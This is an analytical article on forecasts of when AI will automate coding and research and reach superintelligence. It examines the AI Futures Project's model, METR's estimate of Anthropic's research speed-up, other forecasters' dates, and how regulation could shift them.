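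The growth rate also relies on surveys. The figure Anthropic's employees reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Part of that growth came from one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for other researchers who thought growth was slower. If employees exaggerate by the same factor every time, this distorts the growth rate less than the level, but the growth rate is also distorted if they exaggerate more as the tools get more exciting.

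The revenue method uses a pattern in past data: the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses how much an AI company would earn once it had an AC, finds the index score that matches that revenue, and estimates when AI will reach that score. If the revenue guess is off by a factor of ten, the score shifts by 15 points, which is about a year of progress at the rate the group measured in August.

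Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, coding uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date for AC, and he took this as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is weak evidence because he guessed the parameters for all three. According to the post, the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters.

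### From coding to research taste

An AC can program any experiment but may be poor at deciding which experiments to run, so the model tracks that skill, called research taste, separately. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives when the AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher. The model assumes that taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations on the human scale each time effective compute grows by a given factor, and it uses an exponential function to convert standard deviations into the value a company gets from each experiment.

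In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland both assumed that the best researcher gets four times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher does. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, each standard deviation multiplies the value by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. An AI one standard deviation above the median would get about 1.6 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, and an AI six standard deviations above would get 16 times as much.

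AI research taste has little effect on a company at first, because AIs replace only its weakest researchers. As AIs surpass more of the staff, the company's average taste starts to rise with each new AI. This is one reason the forecasting model can show slow change followed by very fast change.

The main judgment calls are how much taste an AI will have when it becomes an AC and how quickly its taste will then improve. If AI is already nearly as good as the best researchers when it automates coding, SAR follows almost immediately. To estimate the rate of improvement, the group looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures. Kokotajlo sets the rate at 3, the third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, at 2.69, and Lifland at 2.3. The same growth in effective compute therefore improves taste 30% more in Kokotajlo's simulations than in Lifland's.

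Lifland had raised his value from 2.1 because of an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, but the evaluation covered only tasks whose results can be verified. This part of the model therefore uses evidence from verifiable tasks to estimate research taste in general.

### From AI research to every domain

The model estimates whether each improvement arrives sooner than the last once AI does all the research. The group isolates the effect of taste by holding coding and computing power constant. In the median run with Lifland's values, each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of runs, successive doublings take less time. In 17%, they shorten at least as fast as in the group's previous model, where each doubling took about 70% as long as the last.

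If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 17 months when each is 30% shorter than the last and 45 months when each is 20% longer. In the full model, growth in computing power makes progress faster than either calculation suggests. The August version slowed the fastest runs somewhat by including the time a company needs to retrain its models before it can benefit from better algorithms.

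The model tracks only coding and research taste, but Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and superintelligence (ASI) cover virtually every cognitive task. It uses a "very rough" translation from research skill to general skill, so its forecasts for law, negotiation and management rest on evidence about coding. It has no separate estimate of how good AI is at any of these, so it would give the same date for TED-AI whether AI was currently close to the best negotiators or far behind.

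The forecasters have reasons to expect the other domains to follow. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview from August 2026, Lifland recalls that in early 2024 Kokotajlo already thought AI was very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that it mainly lacked training for such tasks. If that is right, progress on long coding tasks removes the main obstacle in every domain. In December 2025, Kokotajlo also took seriously two other limits, AI's difficulty with learning on the job and with learning from few examples. He thought AI might automate research without overcoming either, and that automated research would then overcome both.

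The model assumes that training data improve in proportion to algorithms. Lifland was more worried that they might not, and he moved his forecast for AC later partly for that reason. The assumption is much safer for coding than for domains where data are scarce, but the date of TED-AI depends on those domains.

Halstead's adjustments show how much judgment goes into this last stage. In each run, he limited the time between AC and TED-AI by choosing, with equal probability, no limit or a limit of ten, five or two years. At least a quarter of his runs must therefore reach TED-AI within two years of AC, and at least half within five, regardless of the rest of the model. He set these limits because he expected AI to speed up hardware research, which has little to do with how far AI lags in any particular domain. In 25% of runs he also set a minimum of six months, to allow for delays the model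 leaves out.

### The AI 2027 scenario and its grades

Lifland explains in the interview that the group's best-known date, 2027, was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing *AI 2027* in early 2024, not the output of a model. The group did most of the work on the timelines forecast later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so the appendix mainly explained the group's reasoning. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028, and other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who wrote the story's final text, suggests reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

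AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* covers what happens after the scenario reaches a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than AC, in March 2027. It gives a 15% chance that this system is already a SAR. Otherwise, people working without AI would need a median of four more years to build one, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to ten years. The superhuman coder would speed up research fivefold, cutting the median to just under ten months and the interval to between about four months and two years. The speed-up would keep growing along the way, shortening these times further.

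Because the scenario gives dates, the group can compare its pace with that of real events. The scenario places the superhuman coder 23 months after publication. In early 2026, the group estimated that events were moving at 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 23 months would take 35, and the superhuman coder would arrive in spring 2028. In August, the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and calculated that the automated coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027 at a steady 75%.

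Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. On the group's own figures, the speed-up that AI gave to AI research, which drives the whole scenario, was only 17% of what had been predicted, while revenue was at 80%. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The group explained the low research figure by saying it now thinks AI was helping less at the start of the scenario than it had assumed in 2025. That makes the comparison less clear, but Second Thoughts was right that an average can hide a poor score on the most important quantity.

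The scenario's other predictions for 2026 had mixed results. The biggest miss was on public concern about AI, at least by the survey the group chose to measure it. China also had not merged its AI projects as predicted. The prediction that the best Chinese models would trail by about six months looked roughly right, since the gap on the Epoch index was about four months.

### Eighteen months of revisions

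The forecasters changed their headline milestone twice, so the dates below are not all for the same event. AC is the easiest of the three coding and research milestones, and SAR is the hardest.

| Revision | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 | First published forecasts |
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in 2032 | Changes to the model |
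| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | 50% chance of SAR before 2029 | Slightly earlier than in April | Coding uplift and revenue added |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

In December, the new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. At the upper end of that range, about two of the five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can automate coding. This estimate fell partly because the new model corrected for diminishing returns and partly because it fixed a bug in how the old model filled in the speed-up between present-day AI and a superhuman coder. Assuming slower growth in computing power and staff, counting the computing power that experiments need, and updating estimates of other inputs each added about a year.

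The group moved its forecast later mostly because it had found that its earlier calculation was wrong. Almost none of the change reflected disappointing AI progress. The Japanese editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported the model's headline dates as May 2031 for AC and July 2034 for ASI. The article attributed the delay to power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply, but such limits account for only a minor part of the change.

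Events did prompt the next revision. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With steady four-month doublings, that cut alone would bring AC forward by about six months. That he made so large a cut in response to one model also shows how loosely the threshold was tied to data.

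Halstead published his first forecasts in August. The model gave him a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

### How METR's report became a 1.7x speed-up

The November revision starts from METR's estimates that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7x. Separate causes of a speed-up usually multiply, so this is lower than the 1.8x that addition would give. Two ways of doing the calculation both round to 1.7x. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 2^0.8, or 1.74x. If the other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2x, AI's contribution is 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67x.

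METR's range for the overall pace is 1.3x to 3x. If AI's share were the same 80% across that range, its contribution would be between 1.2x and 2.4x. A contribution of 1.2x would not have surprised the forecasters much, while 2.4x would mean that SAR was even closer.

Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. The chance was small because his medians imply a coding uplift of only about 2.5x by then. On a rough calculation, if coding was half of a researcher's work, as in the estimates for Anthropic, this uplift makes the researcher about 1.6 times as productive. Computing power also limits experiments, so with a labour exponent of 0.55 the pace of progress rises to only about 1.3x. To reach 1.7x, researchers would have to be 2.6 times as productive, which would take a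 coding uplift of nearly 7x if nothing else improved.

The group also calculates that a 1.7x speedup puts actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The 1.7x figure covers all AI progress, including the part that comes from buying more computers, so AI has to speed up software progress by much more than 1.7x to reach it. The scenario's 1.5x speedup at the beginning of 2026 covers only software progress, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

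Being five months ahead after 19 months means moving at about 126% of the scenario's speed. In August, the group had estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of that speed. Both estimates can be right, because the August range averages many quantities and the November figure covers only the research speed-up. But that speed-up was hard to detect in the spring, when the group's figure for it was far behind the scenario, so it has either grown extraordinarily quickly or proved very hard to measure.

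### What the November extrapolations give

Lifland and colleagues turned the new evidence into dates for SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress continuing |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Employees judging their own productivity well |
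| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Anthropic's classification of its own work |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 | How much AI was helping a year earlier |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Software research being able to accelerate itself without more computing power |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match 1.7x | February 2027 | METR's estimate and the rest of the model |

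The straight-line forecast is the most persuasive because it assumes no further acceleration. If progress continued at its recent rate, SAR would still probably arrive by the end of 2027. However, this forecast relies on the forecasters' guess about how quickly research taste improves with general progress.

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use data from Anthropic, and an error in its benchmark scores or surveys would affect several at once. The starting point is also poorly known, as the two dates in the fourth row show. Assuming that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago brings SAR forward by five months, because all of the present speed-up would then have appeared within 12 months.

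The last method produces the earliest date. The group took the runs of its existing model, discarded those that did not match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026, and checked when the rest reached SAR. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's runs reached 1.7x, so the date comes from a few unusual runs. In most of them, AI already had good research taste by September 2026, typically that of a median researcher.

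Discarding the other runs shows what follows if METR is right, but the forecaster has to account separately for the chance that METR is wrong. A forecaster might give a 4% chance to a true speed-up of at least 1.7x, and think that METR would report a result like this one 50% of the time if the speed-up were that large and 10% of the time if it were not. After the report, that forecaster should raise the chance to 17%. Someone who distrusted the model and started at 20% should raise it to 56%. How much a forecaster updates therefore depends as much on their trust in the old model as on the new evidence, and a group whose model has just failed has good reason to trust it less.

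The forecast also depends on how recently the speed-up began. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that had a speed-up of 1.2x in May as well as 1.7x in November, SAR came later. Between those months, the part of the speed-up above 1x grows 3.5-fold, from 0.2 to 0.7. If it kept growing at that rate, AI would be speeding up progress by 9.6x in November 2027. If the May figure had been 1.4x, the same method would give only 3.1x.

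### What the forecasters think they got wrong

The group considered changing both the values and the structure of its model, and reached no firm conclusion about why it had been so surprised. One of its leading possible explanations concerns the period just before AC, when AI can do most coding but not all of it. In the model, such AI gives only a modest speed-up, because people still have to do the rest. The December version had deliberately lowered these early gains, which was one of the main reasons its dates moved later. If the November estimate is right, the December version probably lowered them too much.

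The runs that matched METR's figure suggest that the forecasters instead underestimated how far research taste had advanced. The difference matters for superintelligence because better taste brings SAR closer directly, whereas an unexpectedly large benefit from coding agents might fade once coding stops being the slow part of research. That benefit is also weaker evidence of AI's ability to choose experiments. The fourth extrapolation in the table can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it only shows that each point of capability now brings more uplift than it used to.

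A third possibility is that the speed-up is smaller than 1.7x and the model needs less correction. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out a hiring spree, new data or a single research breakthrough as the full explanation because none could account for how long the acceleration had lasted. Outsiders can hardly check this because of Anthropic's redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The forecasters named the report as their most important source, so these doubts also apply to their new dates.

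Naam uses internal records from OpenAI and Google and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks they show that AI's performance on real work is far behind both *AI 2027* and the METR trend. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic because it hasn't published equally detailed records, so the disagreement partly reflects differences between companies as well as between people. Part of his criticism no longer applies, because the group has relied less on time horizons since August and the 1.7x figure doesn't use them. But METR's estimate still depends heavily on benchmark scores, and Naam's main complaint is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in messy work.

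### Whether the reversals count against the forecasts

In December 2025, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027. Eleven months later he thought that SAR, a harder milestone, would probably arrive by the end of that year. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 predictions* had asked whether swings like this come with any warning. Another commenter there quoted Scott Alexander's review of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which had a median of 2050. Cotra predicted spending and hardware prices well, but one wrong input can easily outweigh several good ones. She assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. A thousandfold improvement takes 26 years at 30% and a little over six at 200%.

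Some of the changes followed rules that the forecasters had set in advance. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he would move his forecast earlier if benchmark trends continued and AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. He thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. By April the trend had continued, and he moved his forecast earlier.

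He also wrote in December that he had private information and expected his next revision to move his forecast earlier. Forecasters who expect to revise in a particular direction should already have moved at least part of the way. Lifland's habit of adding time for unknown errors has a similar weakness. It improved his forecast in 2025, when the model overestimated the speed of progress, but made it worse in 2026, when the model underestimated it.

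Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November revision but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He asks why forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's benchmark index, when the companies had been describing faster internal progress for months. If he is right, much of the apparent jump is a delayed response to older evidence, and the dates forecast in April and August were too late when the group published them. The earliest of the November dates will be tested soon, because half of the runs that match METR's figure reach SAR by February 2027.

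## Why other forecasters moved by different amounts

Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project read the same METR report in November 2026, and their forecasts still differ by a decade or more. The size of each forecaster's change is a poor guide to how much the report impressed them, because it also depends on what they expected beforehand. For example, someone who already believed that Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace had no reason to change their forecast.

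Paul Christiano, Dwarkesh Patel and Zvi Mowshowitz gave new forecasts within two weeks of the report. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave his in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Several other well-known forecasts predate the report. Scott Alexander had published his by June in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded his in July for *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), and Ryan Greenblatt had given his by August in an interview with Patel.

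| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | 13 November | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Christiano | 16 November | AI much better than humans at almost everything | One chance in three within a year, if development does not slow |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Erdil | 27 November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
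| Greenblatt | By August | Full automation of AI research | About 2030 or 2031 |
| Greenblatt | By August | AI better than humans at any job it tries | Median of about 2033 |
| Wiblin | July | Full automation of AI research | Imaginable in 2027, plausible in 2028 |
| Alexander | By June | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

Patel moved his date by several years in about three months, mostly because he considered what AI's progress on checkable tasks implied for AI research. Wiblin moved his by about one year over the first half of 2026. Christiano, as Mowshowitz quotes him, made two large updates in the two months before he spoke. One came from AI's results in mathematics and computer science, and the other from what METR and Anthropic reported about the pace of progress. His forecast doesn't account for the Riemann proof, which Alpöge published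 four days later.

None of these figures comes from a model like the AI Futures Project's. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), a series of lectures from the same month, Christiano says he has no quantitative model or comparable past events for calculating the risk of an AI takeover, and that any number is a subjective opinion. The same presumably applies to his one-in-three estimate.

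### How definitions produce different dates

Patel calls his milestone superintelligence, but the AI he describes would only be a TED-AI under the AI Futures Project's definitions. Christiano's milestone is closer to ASI, so his forecast is even more aggressive than the two headlines suggest. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in March, in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, that superintelligence has already arrived. He agrees that people are still better than AI at some tasks, but he argues that AI could be superintelligent without beating people at everything, because humans came to dominate the planet even though chimpanzees have better working memory. His date differs from Patel's mainly because he means something different by superintelligence.

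Greenblatt's two medians are two or three years apart, but he also expects AI to beat people at every job within about a year of automating AI research. These are consistent, because the difference between two medians need not equal the typical wait between the two events. Suppose a forecaster considers five futures equally likely.

| Future | AI research automated | Wait | AI better at every job |
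|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 1 year | 2029 |
| B | 2029 | 1 year | 2030 |
| C | 2030 | 6 years | 2036 |
| D | 2032 | 1 year | 2033 |
| E | 2040 | 1 year | 2041 |

The median dates are 2030 for automating research and 2033 for automating every job, which are three years apart, but in four of the five futures the gap is only one year. Subtracting one published median from another therefore doesn't show how long the forecaster expects the slower domains to lag.

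The wording of a question can by itself move a forecast by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for when they could fully automate every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. A 69-year gap between forecasts of nearly the same event is a good reason not to rely on either median.

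In late July 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus estimated that "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. To count as weakly general, a single system must be able to pass a set of tests in language, mathematics and a video game. The stronger definition also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. Slow progress in robotics can therefore delay the later date, although superintelligence doesn't require a body.

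Some sceptics forecast AI's effects on the economy, which can come long after AI is able to cause them. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that the transformation will take decades because there are so many bottlenecks between capability and impact. In a July keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says this view applies only if there is no discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, where AI keeps making better AI. He said this before METR's report, which is evidence about that exception.

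Alexander avoids the confusion by making two forecasts. One is the date when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the other is how long it would then take for AI to actually do half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. By comparison, he says, personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. Alexander could therefore agree with Narayanan about the economy in 2035 while expecting far more capable AI by then than Narayanan does.

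### The weight given to AI research

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. In this scenario, computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed, but better AIs use them more efficiently to make still better AIs. The loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement and might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

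If Erdil's figure is 15% and Kokotajlo's is 55%, Erdil's odds are 0.18 and Kokotajlo's are 1.22, about seven times as high. By Bayes' rule, new evidence would bring Erdil to Kokotajlo's view only if it were about seven times as likely if the singularity is coming as it would be otherwise. A few more benchmark records would not be enough, because companies would probably set those in either case. A clear measurement showing that each generation of models speeds up research more than the last might be enough.

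Erdil's median is 2040, but he also sees a substantial chance of much earlier arrival. Assuming a software-only singularity would bring full automation, he gives about 15% to the next three years, or five percentage points a year. Reaching 50% by the end of 2040 then requires another 35 points over the following 11 years, or just over three a year. He apparently sees more risk per year in the next three years than in the 11 after them, which is unusual for someone many readers would call a sceptic.

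In his reply to critics, Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. Still, GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at basically everything, and he expects automated AI research to produce a jump of that size in a single year.

One of those critics, Cindy Wu, objected that researchers must first define a measure of progress that an AI can't game, and that defining one is most of the work. Patel answers that good measures of general ability already exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how quickly a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that past inventions spread well beyond the problems that prompted them. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture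 behind today's language models, for translation, but it also worked for generating text and images.

Wu's objection also concerns data. On this point, Patel cites a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which Patel supported with tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Han compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. Machine learning researchers can do both without knowing anything about law or medicine, so an AI doing this research presumably could too.

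This is good evidence about pretraining, but many of the slower domains are held back at a later stage of training. Patel himself has described companies hiring hundreds of lawyers and consultants to write examples and grading criteria. Han's result would apply to those domains only if an AI researcher could replace these specialists as well as the filters.

### The expected lag in other domains

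AI's poor performance at messy work was the only evidence from the first half of 2026 that made Wiblin expect AGI later. He calls work messy when it has vague goals, unexpected problems and results that take weeks or months to appear. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although the later graders were AI models.

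AI agents have done less well at running businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put one in charge of a café in Stockholm and another in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent hired two baristas and arranged an electricity supply. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so the agents' decisions are better evidence of their ability than these losses are.

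AI has improved faster at running a simulated business. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. Models' final balances rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. The benchmark's creators think a good human player could exceed $60,000, a level AI would reach in a little over nine months if balances kept growing tenfold a year. But the best strategy in the simulation involves the strange tactic of bargaining suppliers down to almost nothing, so a model that masters it may still be unable to run a real shop.

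Wiblin wants to know whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or at messy ones, and he thinks no existing evaluation can answer this. No company has published how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks, either. So a forecaster who expects a lag of one year and another who expects ten can both accept all the results above.

Predictions about tasks outside coding and mathematics would help to distinguish them. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in the same year. If AI managed Erdil's two tasks but little else outside its strongest domains, a long lag between domains would look more likely.

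Yann LeCun compared AI to a teenage driver after METR's report came out, in response to the Riemann proof. His comparison is about how much data AI needs and doesn't address METR's evidence on the pace of research. Gary Marcus's objection to measuring AI at 50% success is likewise a reason to expect a long delay before AI can do whole jobs, but neither argument implies a particular date.

### Trust in company data

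In the spring, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Greenblatt put the true figure at around 1.6x. Todd calculates that a gain of that size would raise the pace of AI progress only about 1.2-fold.

Todd expected something like AGI in three to four years if progress stayed on trend, and in one to two years if it accelerated. Doubling the pace would cut three to four years to one and a half to two years, so his two ranges are roughly consistent with METR's later estimate of 2x. By this reasoning, whether one trusts that single estimate changes the expected date by about two years. Greenblatt's lower figure may have been right when he gave it, since it was for an earlier model.

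Wiblin's July forecast depended on a reading of Anthropic's data that newer data have weakened. Mythos had represented roughly six months of progress in three, but its successor, released two months later, seemed to return to the old rate. He concluded that Anthropic had probably gained a one-off advantage by training an unusually large model from scratch. He warned that he was relying on two data points, and that another fast release would be a big deal. METR's analysis, which included several later models, pointed to a longer-lasting acceleration.

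Ramez Naam argued against an imminent intelligence explosion in September, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), so he was not responding to METR. He trusts records of real research tasks more than benchmark scores, so he and the forecasters who changed their estimates in November disagree partly about which company figures to believe. Anthropic could help settle this disagreement by publishing task records as detailed as OpenAI's.

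### Who has been too slow and who too fast

Christiano says that the most obvious way he has been wrong is that AI has moved much faster than he anticipated. In March he wrote, in a passage that Wiblin quotes, that AI was around the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2021. His 8% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 is one forecast that readers can score. The Brier score is

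score = (probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Christiano scores 0.85 on the medal, the experts in the 2022 tournament 0.84, and the superforecasters 0.95. Eliezer Yudkowsky, at 16%, scores 0.71. Anyone who had said 50% would have scored 0.25. A single event can't show who is the better forecaster, but all of them erred in the same direction.

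Other people reversed themselves within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and said that making them work would take a decade. Two months later he described the new coding agents as a powerful alien tool. Wiblin spent the start of 2026 preparing a video on why timelines were getting longer, and calls it perhaps the worst-timed thing he has published. In it he argued that more than half of AI's gains in 2025 might have come from using more computing power on each answer, which would soon make AI uneconomical. Redwood Research then found that successful AI work on METR's tasks still cost about 3% of what a person would charge, even as the tasks got longer.

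Dario Amodei's best-known miss was in the other direction. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He has since said this came true at Anthropic but not yet across the industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, judges the prediction "clearly wrong" and thinks Amodei was too optimistic about AI coding, or at least about its adoption. Anthropic later put the share of its own code written by Claude at only 80%, though it may have counted code differently.

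In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*, Amodei says that AI in general has advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. An error of that size matters much more for an event that may be one to four years away than it did when he was forecasting a decade ahead.

People can also score a forecast too early. Wiblin had predicted a renaissance in AI mathematics, and in July 2026 he said it had not arrived. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof two months later, and the Riemann proof followed in November.

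Most of the forecasts that proved too slow concerned mathematics and coding, while those that proved too fast concerned adoption or physical work. Yascha Mounk, for example, remembers someone now famous in Silicon Valley telling him in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers on a nearby field within 18 months. Such examples can be picked to fit the pattern, but Ajeya Cotra made her predictions in advance, and AI still progressed much faster than she predicted in mathematics and about as fast as she predicted in logistics. A forecaster who corrects for past errors should therefore move the forecast for SAR earlier by more than the forecast for TED-AI, and expect a longer gap between them.

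Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, expects some people to call the short forecasts discredited if 2027 passes without superintelligence. He thinks the forecasters who made them should lose about as much credibility as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance when some others gave him 1%. A Clinton victory would have multiplied the odds that those others were right, relative to Silver, by 0.99 ÷ 0.71, or about 1.4.

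The same calculation works for Christiano's forecast. Suppose a sceptic gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving within the year, while Christiano gives it one in three. If it doesn't arrive, the odds shift towards the sceptic by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.67, which is again 1.4, so someone who trusted the two equally should now favour the sceptic by 59% to 41%. If it does arrive, the odds shift towards Christiano by a factor of 0.33 ÷ 0.05, or nearly seven. But Christiano's forecast applies only if AI companies don't slow down. If they do, and superintelligence hasn't arrived by November 2027, that will reveal little about which of the two was right.

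## How regulation can move the date

Paul Christiano assumes that nobody will slow down, and so do Lifland and colleagues in their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. Forecasters rely on evidence such as benchmark scores and company records, which is little help in predicting what governments will do. Many also publish forecasts to influence governments. Lifland and colleagues, for example, call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they gave a later date because they expected people to heed their warning, they would weaken it.

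The condition makes a forecast harder to score. The group excludes only a "substantial deliberate slowdown", so if 2027 passes without a SAR, people will disagree about whether a six-week delay at one company was substantial. A forecaster can avoid this argument by stating beforehand how many months of delay would void the forecast.

### Adding the chance of regulation

In the invented forecast used earlier, superintelligence (ASI) had a 12% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 28% by 2028, 41% by 2029 and 51% by 2030. Suppose that these figures assume no slowdown and that the forecaster thinks one of three policies will follow.

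| Policy | Chance of the policy | Effect | ASI by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 50% | None | 51% |
| Moderate rules | 30% | Every date moves back one year | 41% |
| International ban | 20% | Nothing arrives after the end of 2028 | 28% |

The unconditional chance is 0.5 × 51% + 0.3 × 41% + 0.2 × 28%, or 43%. The median moves from 2030 to 2032.

The ban still leaves a 28% chance because ASI might arrive before the ban takes effect. If the ban started a year earlier, the figure in the last row would be 12% and the overall chance 40%. A law that takes two years to pass can't delay ASI that arrives in one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

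The calculation also assumes that a ban is equally likely however fast AI advances. Governments may be more willing to act when progress is alarming, which is also when ASI is close. In the example, ASI has a 23% chance of arriving in 2029 or 2030 if nobody intervenes. A ban in a fifth of those futures removes 4.6 percentage points. If alarm doubled the chance of a ban in those futures, the reduction would be 9.2 points. But very fast progress could leave governments no time to react, so a forecaster has to decide which effect is stronger.

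### What each kind of rule delays

Some rules delay the creation of a capability, while others only delay its release to the public.

| Rule | What it acts on | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | The size of training runs | Creation, in every domain |
| Limit on research, or on AI doing research | Better algorithms | Creation, in every domain |
| Test required before training | The start of a training run | Creation |
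| Test required before release | Sales and public access | Release |
| Restriction on one capability, such as hacking | Access to that skill, or training in it | Release or creation, in one domain |
| Export control | Chips or models sent abroad | Creation or release in other countries |

The distinction matters a great deal for a SAR, because a company can use one to speed up its own research without selling it. A rule that applies only to release would delay this internal use only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for the next model and the user data that improves it.

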